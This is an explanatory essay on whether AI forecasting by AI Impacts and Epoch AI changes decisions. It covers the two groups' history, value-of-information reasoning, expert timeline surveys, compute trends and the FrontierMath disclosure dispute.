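# Why Epoch AI and AI Impacts say AI forecasting helps people decide, and why critics doubt it

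## Two research groups and what makes a forecast useful

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, how quickly it will improve around that point, and what will follow. The research groups AI Impacts and Epoch AI work on these questions, and both hold that the answers should change what funders, governments and safety researchers do today. Critics reply that most sensible actions are the same whether advanced AI is three years away or thirty, so a more precise date would change very little. The dispute is partly about whether anyone can forecast AI well and partly about whether forecasts change decisions, since even a perfectly accurate forecast is useless if all its readers would have done the same thing without it.

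### AI Impacts and Epoch AI

AI Impacts is older than Epoch AI and now much smaller. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace, who has a background in philosophy and economics, founded it in 2014, according to *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out where money and effort do the most good. Both founders had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* reported in January 2015 that a targeted donation to MIRI had paid for a sturdier version of the AI Impacts website.

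The same month, Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, described the project as "something like a (brief) encyclopedia of semi-original AI forecasting research". It aimed to break huge questions, like when AI will surpass human abilities, into smaller ones that have some evidence behind them, such as how much computer hardware would match a human brain or how steadily particular subfields of AI have progressed. Each question got its own page, which the researchers meant to keep revising. The topics can look eccentric. Stewart and Grace (2022) report that the year's work included a literature review on the cognitive abilities of honeybees, an analysis of sudden jumps in the altitude record for manned flight, and a wider search for such jumps in the history of technology.

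The group's other main product is a survey. Since 2016 the group has asked researchers who publish at the top AI conferences and journals when AI will reach human-level capabilities, how fast progress will be and how good or bad the consequences may be. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

AI Impacts grew from two full-time staff to seven in 2022. At the end of that year, Stewart and Grace reported that it had about $662,000, enough for five to eight months. Recent funding had come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype ($546,000, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund), and from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy ($364,893). By late November 2026 AI Impacts had shrunk. It listed Grace as its only researcher, with two support staff and eighteen past contributors, including Christiano, and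 it worked out of MIRI. It still publishes essays and has now released the results of the 2024 survey, but most of its reference wiki dates from before 2023.

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. They turned it into an organisation in April 2022, after their paper on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) attracted interest. Jaime Sevilla, now its chief executive, led a founding team that also included Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. In its founding statement, Epoch AI set out to clarify "when and how" transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI whose effect on society could be as large as that of the industrial revolution. It planned to use data on past trends in its forecasting models, and to learn from building the models which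 trends most needed measuring.

Epoch's report on 2022 lists 13 staff, equal to nine full-time posts, and a single grant of $1.96 million. In 2025 it had 21 full-time staff, raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million, according to Epoch AI (2026). In October 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted it $22.7 million. That is almost half of the nearly $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022 listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*.

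Epoch also sells research and model testing to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and to public bodies such as the EU AI Office and the UK's science and technology department. It keeps some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains from them would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. It makes no policy recommendations. For example, it will estimate how many developers a proposed compute threshold would cover, but leaves others to decide whether the threshold is a good idea.

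Most of what Epoch produced in the autumn of 2026 measures the present or the near future. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter was doubling every nine months. They also presented a new tool that tracks which countries import AI chips, and a record score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one number. Three weeks earlier, in the same newsletter, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described a trial in which Epoch gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own staff's work to test whether AI could do their jobs. They concluded "not yet". In a more forward-looking piece for the newsletter, Stewart (2026) gave an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion for the number of AI agents that could soon be running, assuming they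 use cheap models.

The stated mission has also widened. The founders wrote about when and how transformative AI would be developed, while Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* gives the goal as improving public understanding of AI's "drivers, progress, and impact". A critic's argument that arrival dates are of little use therefore doesn't automatically count against a database of chip imports.

### When AI arrives and how fast it changes

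A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. The level has to be stated because forecasters use different milestones. AI Impacts usually writes of human-level AI, Epoch's founders wrote of transformative AI, and many others use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a narrower milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human team in the world and have no AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo (once a contributor to AI Impacts), who expected it soonest, had put the chance of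 it happening before 2029 at only 50%.

A timeline is most useful as a probability distribution, with a chance for each year or span of years. Two forecasters might both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, while one gives it a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and the other gives it 25%. The shared 2035 date hides that difference, which should matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to fund emergency preparations.

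Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Grace distinguished this from the arrival date from the start. The two can combine in any way. AGI might be seventy years off and then transform everything in a week, or arrive in seven years and take another decade to pull far ahead of people. The arrival date determines how much time there is to prepare, while takeoff speed determines how much anyone can still fix once the change is under way. In a ten-year takeoff, a government could watch the early harms and write laws in response, but in a one-week takeoff it would have to rely almost entirely on what it had ready on the first day.

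Lifland and colleagues forecast both when AI research will be automated and how fast AI will improve afterward. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the author. Because they forecast an automated researcher in 2027, this implies a large chance that only months will separate the two milestones. Someone who accepts their start date but rejects the speed would want to prepare for quite different things than someone who accepts the speed but rejects the date.

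### What a forecast is worth

Decision theorists have a standard measure of whether it pays to find something out, the value of information. It is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. To work it out for a study, list the signals (the possible findings) that the study could produce. For each signal, find the option that would then look best and its expected payoff. Average these best payoffs, weighting each by how likely its signal is, and subtract the expected payoff of the option that looks best without any study:

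VOI = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[U(a) | s] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here s is a signal, P(s) is its probability, a is an available option, U(a) is that option's payoff, and E is an expected value, meaning an average weighted by probability. The result is never negative, since a decision-maker can always ignore a signal, but it leaves out the money and time the study takes.

An invented example shows how this works for AI timelines. A funder can pay for one programme and thinks AGI is equally likely to come early or late. Programme A might be a rush to make today's AI systems safer, and programme B a slow effort to train a new generation of researchers. A would do 10 units of good if AGI comes early and 4 if it comes late, while B would do 2 and 12. In the field's terms, A has more leverage on early timelines and B on late ones, meaning that the same money does more good if that timeline turns out to be true.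 The table also includes a third programme, C, which the funder does not have yet.

| Programme | Payoff if AGI is early | Payoff if AGI is late | Expected payoff at 50% early | At 60% early | At 40% early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If A and B are the only options, each is worth 7 on average. If the funder could learn the date for certain before choosing, it would pick A in the early case and get 10, or B in the late case and get 12. The two cases are equally likely, so it would get 11 on average, which makes certainty about the date worth 4 more than choosing without it.

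No real study would give the funder certainty, but one might move its probability of "early" to either 60% or 40%, with equal chances of each. At 60% the funder picks A and expects 7.6, and at 40% it picks B and expects 8. The average is 7.8, so the study is worth 0.8, a fifth of the value of certainty. It could still be worth funding if it costs little and the programmes are large.

Suppose the funder can also choose C, a robust action, meaning one that does well under every timeline considered plausible. C yields 9 either way. The funder would choose C today and again after the study, whatever the result, because neither A at 7.6 nor B at 8 reaches 9, so the study is now worth nothing. Certainty would still be worth 2, since knowing the date would let the funder collect 10 or 12 instead of 9. But a forecast would change the choice only if it raised the probability of "early" above five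 in six or lowered it below three in ten. Much of the disagreement over AI forecasting is about whether real choices look like A and B, or whether something like C is usually available.

A forecast has value only if the options rank differently under different dates. It can lack value even without a robust programme like C. If A's payoff were 10 in the early case and 13 in the late one, A would beat B on any date, and knowing the date for certain would have no value. AI Impacts says it works on "decision-relevant" questions. In these terms, a question is decision-relevant when its answer could change which option someone should choose.

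The forecast must also move beliefs far enough to change the choice. The example is favorable to forecasting because a funder at 50% is indifferent between A and B, so any shift in the probability settles the choice. If the same funder starts at 70% early, A is worth 8.2 and B is worth 5. A study that shifts the probability by ten points in either direction leaves A ahead, so it has no value for this choice. The probability would have to fall below 50% to change the funder's mind.

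Finally, someone must be able to act on the forecast, with money or authority that is still uncommitted when it arrives. Suppose again that A and B are the only options, and that waiting for the study delays the start of A and cuts its payoff in the early case from 10 to 7, while B loses nothing. If the study then points to "early", A is worth only 5.8 and the funder takes B at 6. If it points to "late", B is worth 8. The average is 7, which the funder could have had by choosing at once, so the delay cancels the whole gain from the study. Real forecasts take time too. AI Impacts' most recent survey dates from 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". That wait hardly matters to a funder who expects AGI in 2060, but for one who expects it in 2027, the wait is a large part of the time left.

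## The reasons Epoch AI and AI Impacts give

### AI Impacts' two premises

Grace launched the AI Impacts blog in January 2015 with two premises. The first is that the details of AI's arrival matter to people deciding what to do now. Having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy, and brain emulations (software copies of human brains) call for different preparations than AI built from scratch. The second is that data and careful reasoning can "substantially educate our guesses" about those details.

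AI Impacts' argument depends on both the claim about evidence and the claim about decisions. Grace backed the first with things researchers could measure, such as the effect of extra labour on software progress. She supported the second only with contrasts like seven years against seventy, and didn't say which preparations would differ. Constantin (2015) put the point about decisions more strongly in *AI timelines and strategies*, a guest post on the AI Impacts blog that August, writing that the correct strategy for reducing AI risk "depends sharply on the timeline". AI Impacts noted that guest posts didn't necessarily reflect its own views.

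Grace hoped to help researchers and funders who were already choosing how to direct their efforts on AI, and people still deciding whether to prioritise AI over the world's other problems. Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023), the summary of a $49,310 grant to the project, similarly says that "increasingly many decisions depend on guesses" about human-level AI. For instance, anyone who pays for a five-year doctoral programme in AI safety is assuming that human-level AI won't arrive before the students finish. A forecaster can at least make that assumption explicit, but this helps only if the forecast is better than the guess it replaces.

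### Grace's case for "understanding the situation"

Grace (2022) published *Why work at AI Impacts?* in March 2022, when AI Impacts was starting to hire. It is a personal post and a recruitment pitch, but it goes much further than the 2015 premises.

She thinks advanced AI may well threaten humanity's survival. If it doesn't, she adds, showing that would free many capable people to work on real problems. She divides work on AI risk into "intervening", which includes technical safety research and governance, and "understanding the situation", which means working out what will happen with AI, and to society, under different interventions. She tentatively claims that the next person with general skills would do more good by improving everyone's understanding than by joining the best available intervention, though she says she goes back and forth on whether understanding is better or only almost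 as good.

People who intervene learn things too, but Grace thinks they seldom learn whether their goal is worth reaching. Someone trying to get AI labs to cooperate would learn a lot about how lab staff socialise and how to run events, but very little about whether cooperation would improve the future. She makes an exception for some technical research that reveals what AI systems are like.

To show that answers would change plans, Grace lists the work that would become more valuable under different dates and takeoff speeds. Alignment research, which appears several times, aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

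| If this is true | Work that gains value, according to Grace |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI is 5 years away | Plan what specific actors should do in a world much like today's, and talk to them about it; build relationships with likely actors; align systems much like current ones |
| 20 years away | More basic, slower alignment research; movement building; relationships with institutions instead of individuals |
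| 100 years away | Reduce risks from weaker AI and other nearer technologies; still more basic alignment research; better general institutions; a movement about technological risk broadly, so that people don't lose heart |
| AI becomes superhuman before anyone notices | Look for technical solutions that provably solve the whole problem in advance, even if the odds are poor; coordinate to avoid setting off the change |
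| It takes weeks | Contingency plans for an immediate response |
| It takes years | Contingency plans for a fast response; alignment plans that need some room for trial and error |
| It takes decades | Build systems, watch them and correct them; regulation, public understanding and cooperation |

In March 2022, the five-year row of Grace's list referred to 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues now expect an automated AI researcher. According to the list, someone who accepts their forecast should be talking to particular people about systems much like today's. But Grace wrote the list off the top of her head, and it gives the direction of each answer's effect on decisions but not the size. Alignment research appears under all three dates, so the date affects what kind of research to do more than whether to do it. Critics of forecasting emphasize such overlaps.

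Grace has limited trust in judging forecasting by counting the decisions it might change. She compares the situation to walking down a dark corridor toward an unknown danger. Light helps to tell a dragon from a cliff, which is the sort of large choice in the table. It also helps someone who has already decided to fight the dragon see where to strike and when to jump aside. Even if she were convinced that dragons, cliffs and tar pits all called for basically the same response, she would still very much want to be able to see.

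A value-of-information calculation that compares only a few large programmes would leave out this benefit, because it comes from the many small choices people make within whichever programme they pick. Grace's claim is hard to prove or disprove, since nobody can list those choices in advance. The corridor comparison also makes forecasting seem too reliable, because people can usually trust what they see in a lit corridor, while a forecast about AI can be detailed, confident and wrong.

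Grace also doesn't think that dates are the most useful thing to forecast. In the 2021 interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Filan asked her what AI Impacts should try to answer over the next ten years. She said that sharper timelines were "maybe not that helpful" for guiding other people's actions, because learning that AI was twice as likely to come soon would give them roughly one bit of information about what to do. She was more interested in the details of the scenario, such as whether a single AI would grab everything at once or AI corporations would slowly compete one another into oblivion. She warned that she hadn't considered this answer carefully.

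In a footnote to the 2022 post, she says she often calls her work "AI forecasting" but thinks the phrase wrongly suggests putting numbers on the dates of AI milestones. She also dislikes "AI strategy", because people doing strategy tend to skip the science. For instance, they might ask how bad it would be for the other side to win an AI arms race before checking whether there is an arms race or whether countries are the right units to think about. Most of her questions don't depend on dates, so a proof that dates never matter wouldn't undermine them.

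One reason Grace gives for more people to do this work is that far more labour went into intervening than into understanding. She guessed, without measuring, that the ratio was between ten and a hundred to one. She thought people overestimated how much work went into understanding because they heard so much talk about it at parties and on blogs. The ratio is weak evidence that understanding needs more people unless someone knows what the ratio should be, and Grace says she isn't sure. Her guess is also out of date, because Epoch AI announced its launch a few months after her post and has since raised tens of millions of dollars.

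Grace's argument about multipliers is better. She found it easy to imagine one person-year of research redirecting far more than a person-year of other people's time or money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year-long study has a 2% chance of moving 500 person-years of work into projects that are 10% more useful. The expected gain is 0.02 × 500 × 0.1 = 1 person-year, the same as a year of direct work. With a 10% chance, the gain would be five person-years. But the study must reach people who have labour or money to move. Grace said that such people were asking for help, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and so were people with policy influence.

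She also thought that many shared assumptions would fail a simple check. Chess programs, for example, played at roughly amateur level from the start and took about 50 years to become superhuman. In the interview with Filan, she contrasted this with the common claim that AI progress jumps quickly from below human level to far above it.

When some people asked Grace whether AI Impacts was running out of useful research, she replied that it had a list of about a hundred projects. She also pointed to climate change, where an "army of climate scientists" has worked for decades on a problem she considers less bad and arguably easier to understand. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that a few years of blogging have exhausted the subject of AI forecasting. It is weaker evidence that more research would produce firm answers, because climate scientists can check their models against long temperature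 records, and there is no record of past transitions to human-level AI.

### How Epoch AI's reasons changed

Epoch AI made a much shorter case when it launched in 2022. It said that when and how transformative AI will be developed are "core questions" for decisions by grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. It didn't name any decision that a particular answer would change. Its only support for the claim was a footnote citing a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on why takeoff speeds matter to alignment research.

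Shlegeris argues that the speed of takeoff affects who will do the alignment work. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems show up early in ordinary commercial products, and companies assign their own staff to them. Researchers worried about catastrophe should then look for the problems that companies will neglect. In a fast takeoff there is little warning, and those researchers have to do most of the work themselves. This argument would hold whether the takeoff began in 2027 or in 2050, so the footnote supports the "how" in Epoch's mission far better than the "when".

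By June 2025 Jaime Sevilla was making a different case, which no longer singled out the arrival of transformative AI as a core question. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), he wrote that if people collectively know more about AI, "we will make better decisions on average". He also argued that, by default, a few people working closely on the technology hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. Epoch publishes data so that more of them can see what is going on.

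The newer case is harder to check. Someone can test the older claim, that grantmakers need to know when AI will arrive, by asking them whether a forecast changed their grants. Sevilla's claim is about a whole society's decisions on average, and he says he won't agree with every decision that Epoch's work informs, so a single good or bad decision can't show whether he is right.

On its 2026 mission page, Epoch AI describes a "shared scientific foundation for thinking about AI", free of any agenda and useful to everyone from governments to entrepreneurs. The page still mentions forecasting, but the focus is now AI's impact on the economy and the wider world.

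Epoch stays close to real decisions by working for the people who make them. Before taking on a partner, Sevilla wrote, Epoch asks whether the partner will make important decisions that affect AI's trajectory, and it prefers governments. It also asks whether the project will deepen its own understanding of AI, whether it can publish the work, and whether it can learn from the partner. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, met the last criterion because it could help Epoch better estimate AI's energy demand. Epoch tries to charge at least what industry consultants charge, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and spends the profit mainly on public data and reports. It has since started asking whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

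A client who pays consultants' rates presumably expects to use the answer. That is better evidence that the work helps people decide than a mission statement is, but it shows only that the work is useful to the client.

### Are better-informed decisions better?

A single decision-maker can't expect to lose from information it is free to ignore, but several decision-makers with conflicting aims can. For example, a regulator could use Epoch's research on whether AI companies can keep scaling up through 2030, and on what might stop them, to judge how soon safety rules must be ready. An investor could use the same research to find the tightest bottleneck and invest in easing it, which would bring powerful AI closer. Whether the world gains when both are better informed depends largely on whether faster AI is good.

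Epoch AI is "decidedly neutral" on that question. Its staff disagree, and it says it will keep taking on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, provided their main purpose is public understanding. The clients it lists include governments, AI companies, and the investment firms Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Neutrality makes the data easier for every side to trust, but it also leaves Epoch AI without a standard for judging which of the resulting decisions are better.

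Sevilla's point about insiders is the best defence here. If the AI companies already know most of what Epoch publishes, the data mainly helps everyone else catch up. This is plausible for a public database of chips and models, but much less so for FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known benchmark.

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems meant to show how well AI can handle difficult, unfamiliar reasoning. In January 2025 a writer using the name meemi complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that nobody had publicly disclosed OpenAI's support until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's support either.

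Epoch AI disclosed the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder. Epoch AI later clarified that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

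Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Some commenters thought this didn't address the main danger, which was that OpenAI could run its own copy of the test on many small experimental models and keep whichever design changes raised the score, while the public saw only results for finished models. One commenter who defended the benchmark guessed that the benefit of informing the world outweighed the harm of faster progress, partly because takeoff speed matters more than the arrival date. That may be right, but FrontierMath still widened the insiders' advantage by giving a leading AI company something its rivals and the public lacked.

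Sevilla conceded in *What is Epoch?* that OpenAI's exclusive access had lowered confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equitable access to them, and disclose each one's funders before releasing it.

In April 2025, between the FrontierMath dispute and Sevilla's essay, Besiroglu and two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize. The startup makes training data, benchmarks and simulated workplaces for AI, and aims to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* reprinted a more specific objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who found it "particularly jarring" that people who built evaluations of AI would use "their work on public goods to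 go accelerationist". Ngo then talked to Besiroglu, who denied that the founders had belonged to the AI safety community. Afterward, Ngo called the case a less central example of what he was criticizing, but stood by the criticism.

In *What is Epoch?*, Sevilla replied that Epoch isn't a company incubator. He said it hires people with different beliefs about AI, works with them while their paths fit its mission, and then parts ways. He pointed out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. His reply answers the suspicion that Epoch meant to produce Mechanize, but not Ngo's worry about what people do with the skills and standing they gain from public-interest work, whatever their employer intended.

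Mechanize is also an awkward case for the idea that knowing more about AI leads to better decisions, since its founders knew far more than most people. Mowshowitz thinks much of the disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive. Besiroglu and Erdil didn't expect AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045. If they are right, he writes, speeding up practical automation could make sense, but if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is near, speeding it up leaves less time to prepare and makes a good outcome less likely. In this case the arrival date matters to a real decision, much as Grace argued. But Mowshowitz also thinks the founders had several other reasons. In his reading, they were happy to let AIs control almost all of the world's resources, and a better forecast wouldn't have changed their minds about that.

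## What the surveys and models found, and who says they used them

### Three surveys of AI researchers

In its surveys, AI Impacts asks AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply" than human workers. Respondents must consider what will be possible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Each gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

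For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. AI Impacts put almost the same questions to recent authors from the same two conferences for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Grace, Stewart and colleagues later extended the survey to six conferences and journals and paid respondents $50 each (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The dates in the table come from the 2024 paper.

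| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task, 10% chance by | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 10% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task barely moved. Over the next fourteen months, it moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that time. The larger sample doesn't explain the shift, since respondents from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else. Anyone who had planned around 2060 in the summer of 2022 had a much earlier date to plan around when the new results came out in January 2024.

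Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, so the results could partly reflect who chose to answer. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, they found that people working in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But most of the characteristics they checked had little to do with people's forecasts, which depended far more on how the questions were worded.

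### One survey, several dates

The last two columns of the table come from a question about occupations instead of tasks, namely when machines could do every human job better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks, and the gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly, and the two dates should be close.

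Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Before answering the occupations question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem harder than the phrase "every task" does. Also, only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

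A subtler wording change also moved the date. A random half of the respondents gave the years by which the chance of machines reaching the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that machines would reach it within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both questions ask for the same probability curve, but the first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away, around 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, around 2057. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so the analysts weighted them equally, and the well-known 2047 estimate depends on that choice.

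The result also depends on how the analyst turns each person's answers into a curve and combines the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. When Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

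So a funder can't use the survey to decide which decade to plan for. A funder who would rush to secure today's AI systems if the date were 2040, but would train a new generation of researchers if it were 2116, could justify either choice with the same survey. Asking for years instead of probabilities changed the answer by seventeen years, more than the thirteen-year shift that made the news.

The direction of the shift is more trustworthy because AI Impacts used the same questions in both years. The 50% dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 sample gave an estimate of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from the whole 2022 sample. This is good evidence that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, but it isn't evidence that their new expectations were correct.

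In the journal version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 specific tasks with those from the first survey, in 2016. Researchers now expected AI to manage 15 of these tasks later than they had in 2016, but the date by which they expected it to manage every task, not only these 18, had moved 14 years earlier. Both results can hold, because the date for every task depends on the hardest ones, but they hardly suggest that the respondents had a worked-out picture of how AI would progress.

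In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace calls the forecasts "rough estimates" but argues that even rough guesses can correct a mistake, in this case the common assumption that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it destroying humanity. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In 2023 the median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, so the result can't be due to a few worried enthusiasts.

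The 5% is also imprecise. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. Still, using the survey to correct the belief that nobody in the field was worried requires neither an accurate probability nor a date for advanced AI.

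### The 2023 forecasts in 2026

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 specific tasks, and the tasks respondents thought furthest away were in mathematics. They gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems fit for top journals within 22 years, around 2045, and to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, around 2050.

Those dates already look too late. The hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark has 50 research-level problems written by professors and other mathematicians. By January 2026, a little over two years after the survey, AI models had between them solved 17 of the 48 unpublished ones, according to Epoch AI. Solving a problem set by an expert is easier than finding and proving something new, so the result doesn't test either forecast directly. But it is fast progress so early in a period that was forecast to last more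 than twenty years.

The respondents did better on software. They gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-handling website from scratch, without further human input. METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) found that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. A basic payment site is well within that range, so 2028 was a reasonable guess and perhaps slightly late.

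These checks are lopsided because, before 2050, a forecast for that year can only be shown to be too late. The respondents also expected AI to be able to physically install the wiring in a new house by around 2040. If that takes until 2060, nobody will be able to show that their forecast was too early until after 2040.

Experts still disagree in more recent forecasts, so a funder who wants to follow them has to choose which ones. Josh Rosenberg runs the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and people with strong forecasting records. He has been surprised by how few experts in industry and policy predict the kind of transformation that leaders of AI companies often discuss. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, think there is a large chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

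One way to choose which forecasters to believe is to see who does well on questions that resolve quickly. Epoch AI tried this with the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, and the AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey in which people had predicted that year's changes in AI. Forecasters who expected AGI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of results wasn't enough to decide which group to believe about the longer term.

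### From compute trends to forecasts

Epoch starts from measurements instead of opinions. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the 2022 paper that led to Epoch's founding, Epoch's future staff estimated how much computation was used to train notable AI models. Before about 2010 the amount doubled roughly every 20 months, and afterward roughly every six months. At the later rate, it grows fourfold in one year and 256-fold in four years.

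That figure is useful even to someone with no opinion about AGI. Suppose a regulator writes a fixed compute threshold into law and requires safety tests for any model above it. At the historical rate, a company whose largest model uses a hundredth of the threshold would cross it in a little over three years. The regulator could then decide whether to raise the threshold over time or let the law cover more and more models.

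To turn a trend into a forecast, Epoch AI has to judge whether the trend can continue and how much the extra compute will improve AI. It did both in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. According to Epoch's review of its work in 2025, the researchers extended existing trends in compute, electricity and data to 2030, looked for bottlenecks, and judged that AI companies could probably overcome each one. They then extrapolated how much better AI would become at software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

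A power company could use the first half of that work to decide whether to build new plants or transmission lines, which take years to complete. A research funder could use the second half to decide which laboratory work to automate. The second half relies on a weaker inference, because a forecaster can calculate how much electricity a given number of chips will use but has to infer from past test scores what a model trained on those chips will be able to do.

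Epoch's GATE model, also from 2025, is designed to trace the consequences through the whole economy. In the model, investment in chips and AI research lets machines do more of the work, which raises output and leaves more money to reinvest. If this loop is strong enough, growth becomes explosive. Investing more than a fifth of the economy's yearly output in AI can then be worthwhile, even if nobody is sure how much work machines will eventually be able to do.

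Epoch acknowledges that GATE still needs calibrating with real-world data before it can produce realistic predictions, so a finance ministry shouldn't base its 2030 budget on it. But it could use GATE to find out which assumptions lead to explosive growth, and then watch whether those assumptions are coming true.

Some of Epoch AI's most useful findings involve no forecasting. It uses satellite images and permits to estimate how big data centres are and how fast they are growing. Its first release of 2026 covered sales of AI chips, part of a wider effort to work out how much computing power the main players have. An American official deciding whether to tighten controls on chip exports would want these figures regardless of when they expected AGI to arrive.

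### Who says they used the work

Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions of its work in media and reports in 2025, including a research note from the US Federal Reserve and an International Energy Agency report on AI and energy. AI Impacts keeps a similar list for its 2022 survey, with articles in The New York Times, The Economist and Bloomberg. A citation shows that a writer found a number worth repeating, but not that anyone's analysis depended on it or that anyone made a different decision because of it.

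Epoch also surveyed the people who use its work and published some of the replies. In the most relevant one, Luke Muehlhauser, who runs AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, called AI timelines a "key crux" for Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking strategy, meaning the strategy depends heavily on them. He said Epoch's reports had often supplied numbers for an updated analysis of timelines.

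This is direct evidence against the claim that no serious funder cares about the date. Muehlhauser helps run the kind of organisation that Epoch's founders said needed forecasts, and he described what he used the work for. But he didn't name a grant that Coefficient Giving made, refused or changed because of the analysis. Coefficient Giving is also Epoch's largest known funder, so he had reason to think well of the work before Epoch asked him about it.

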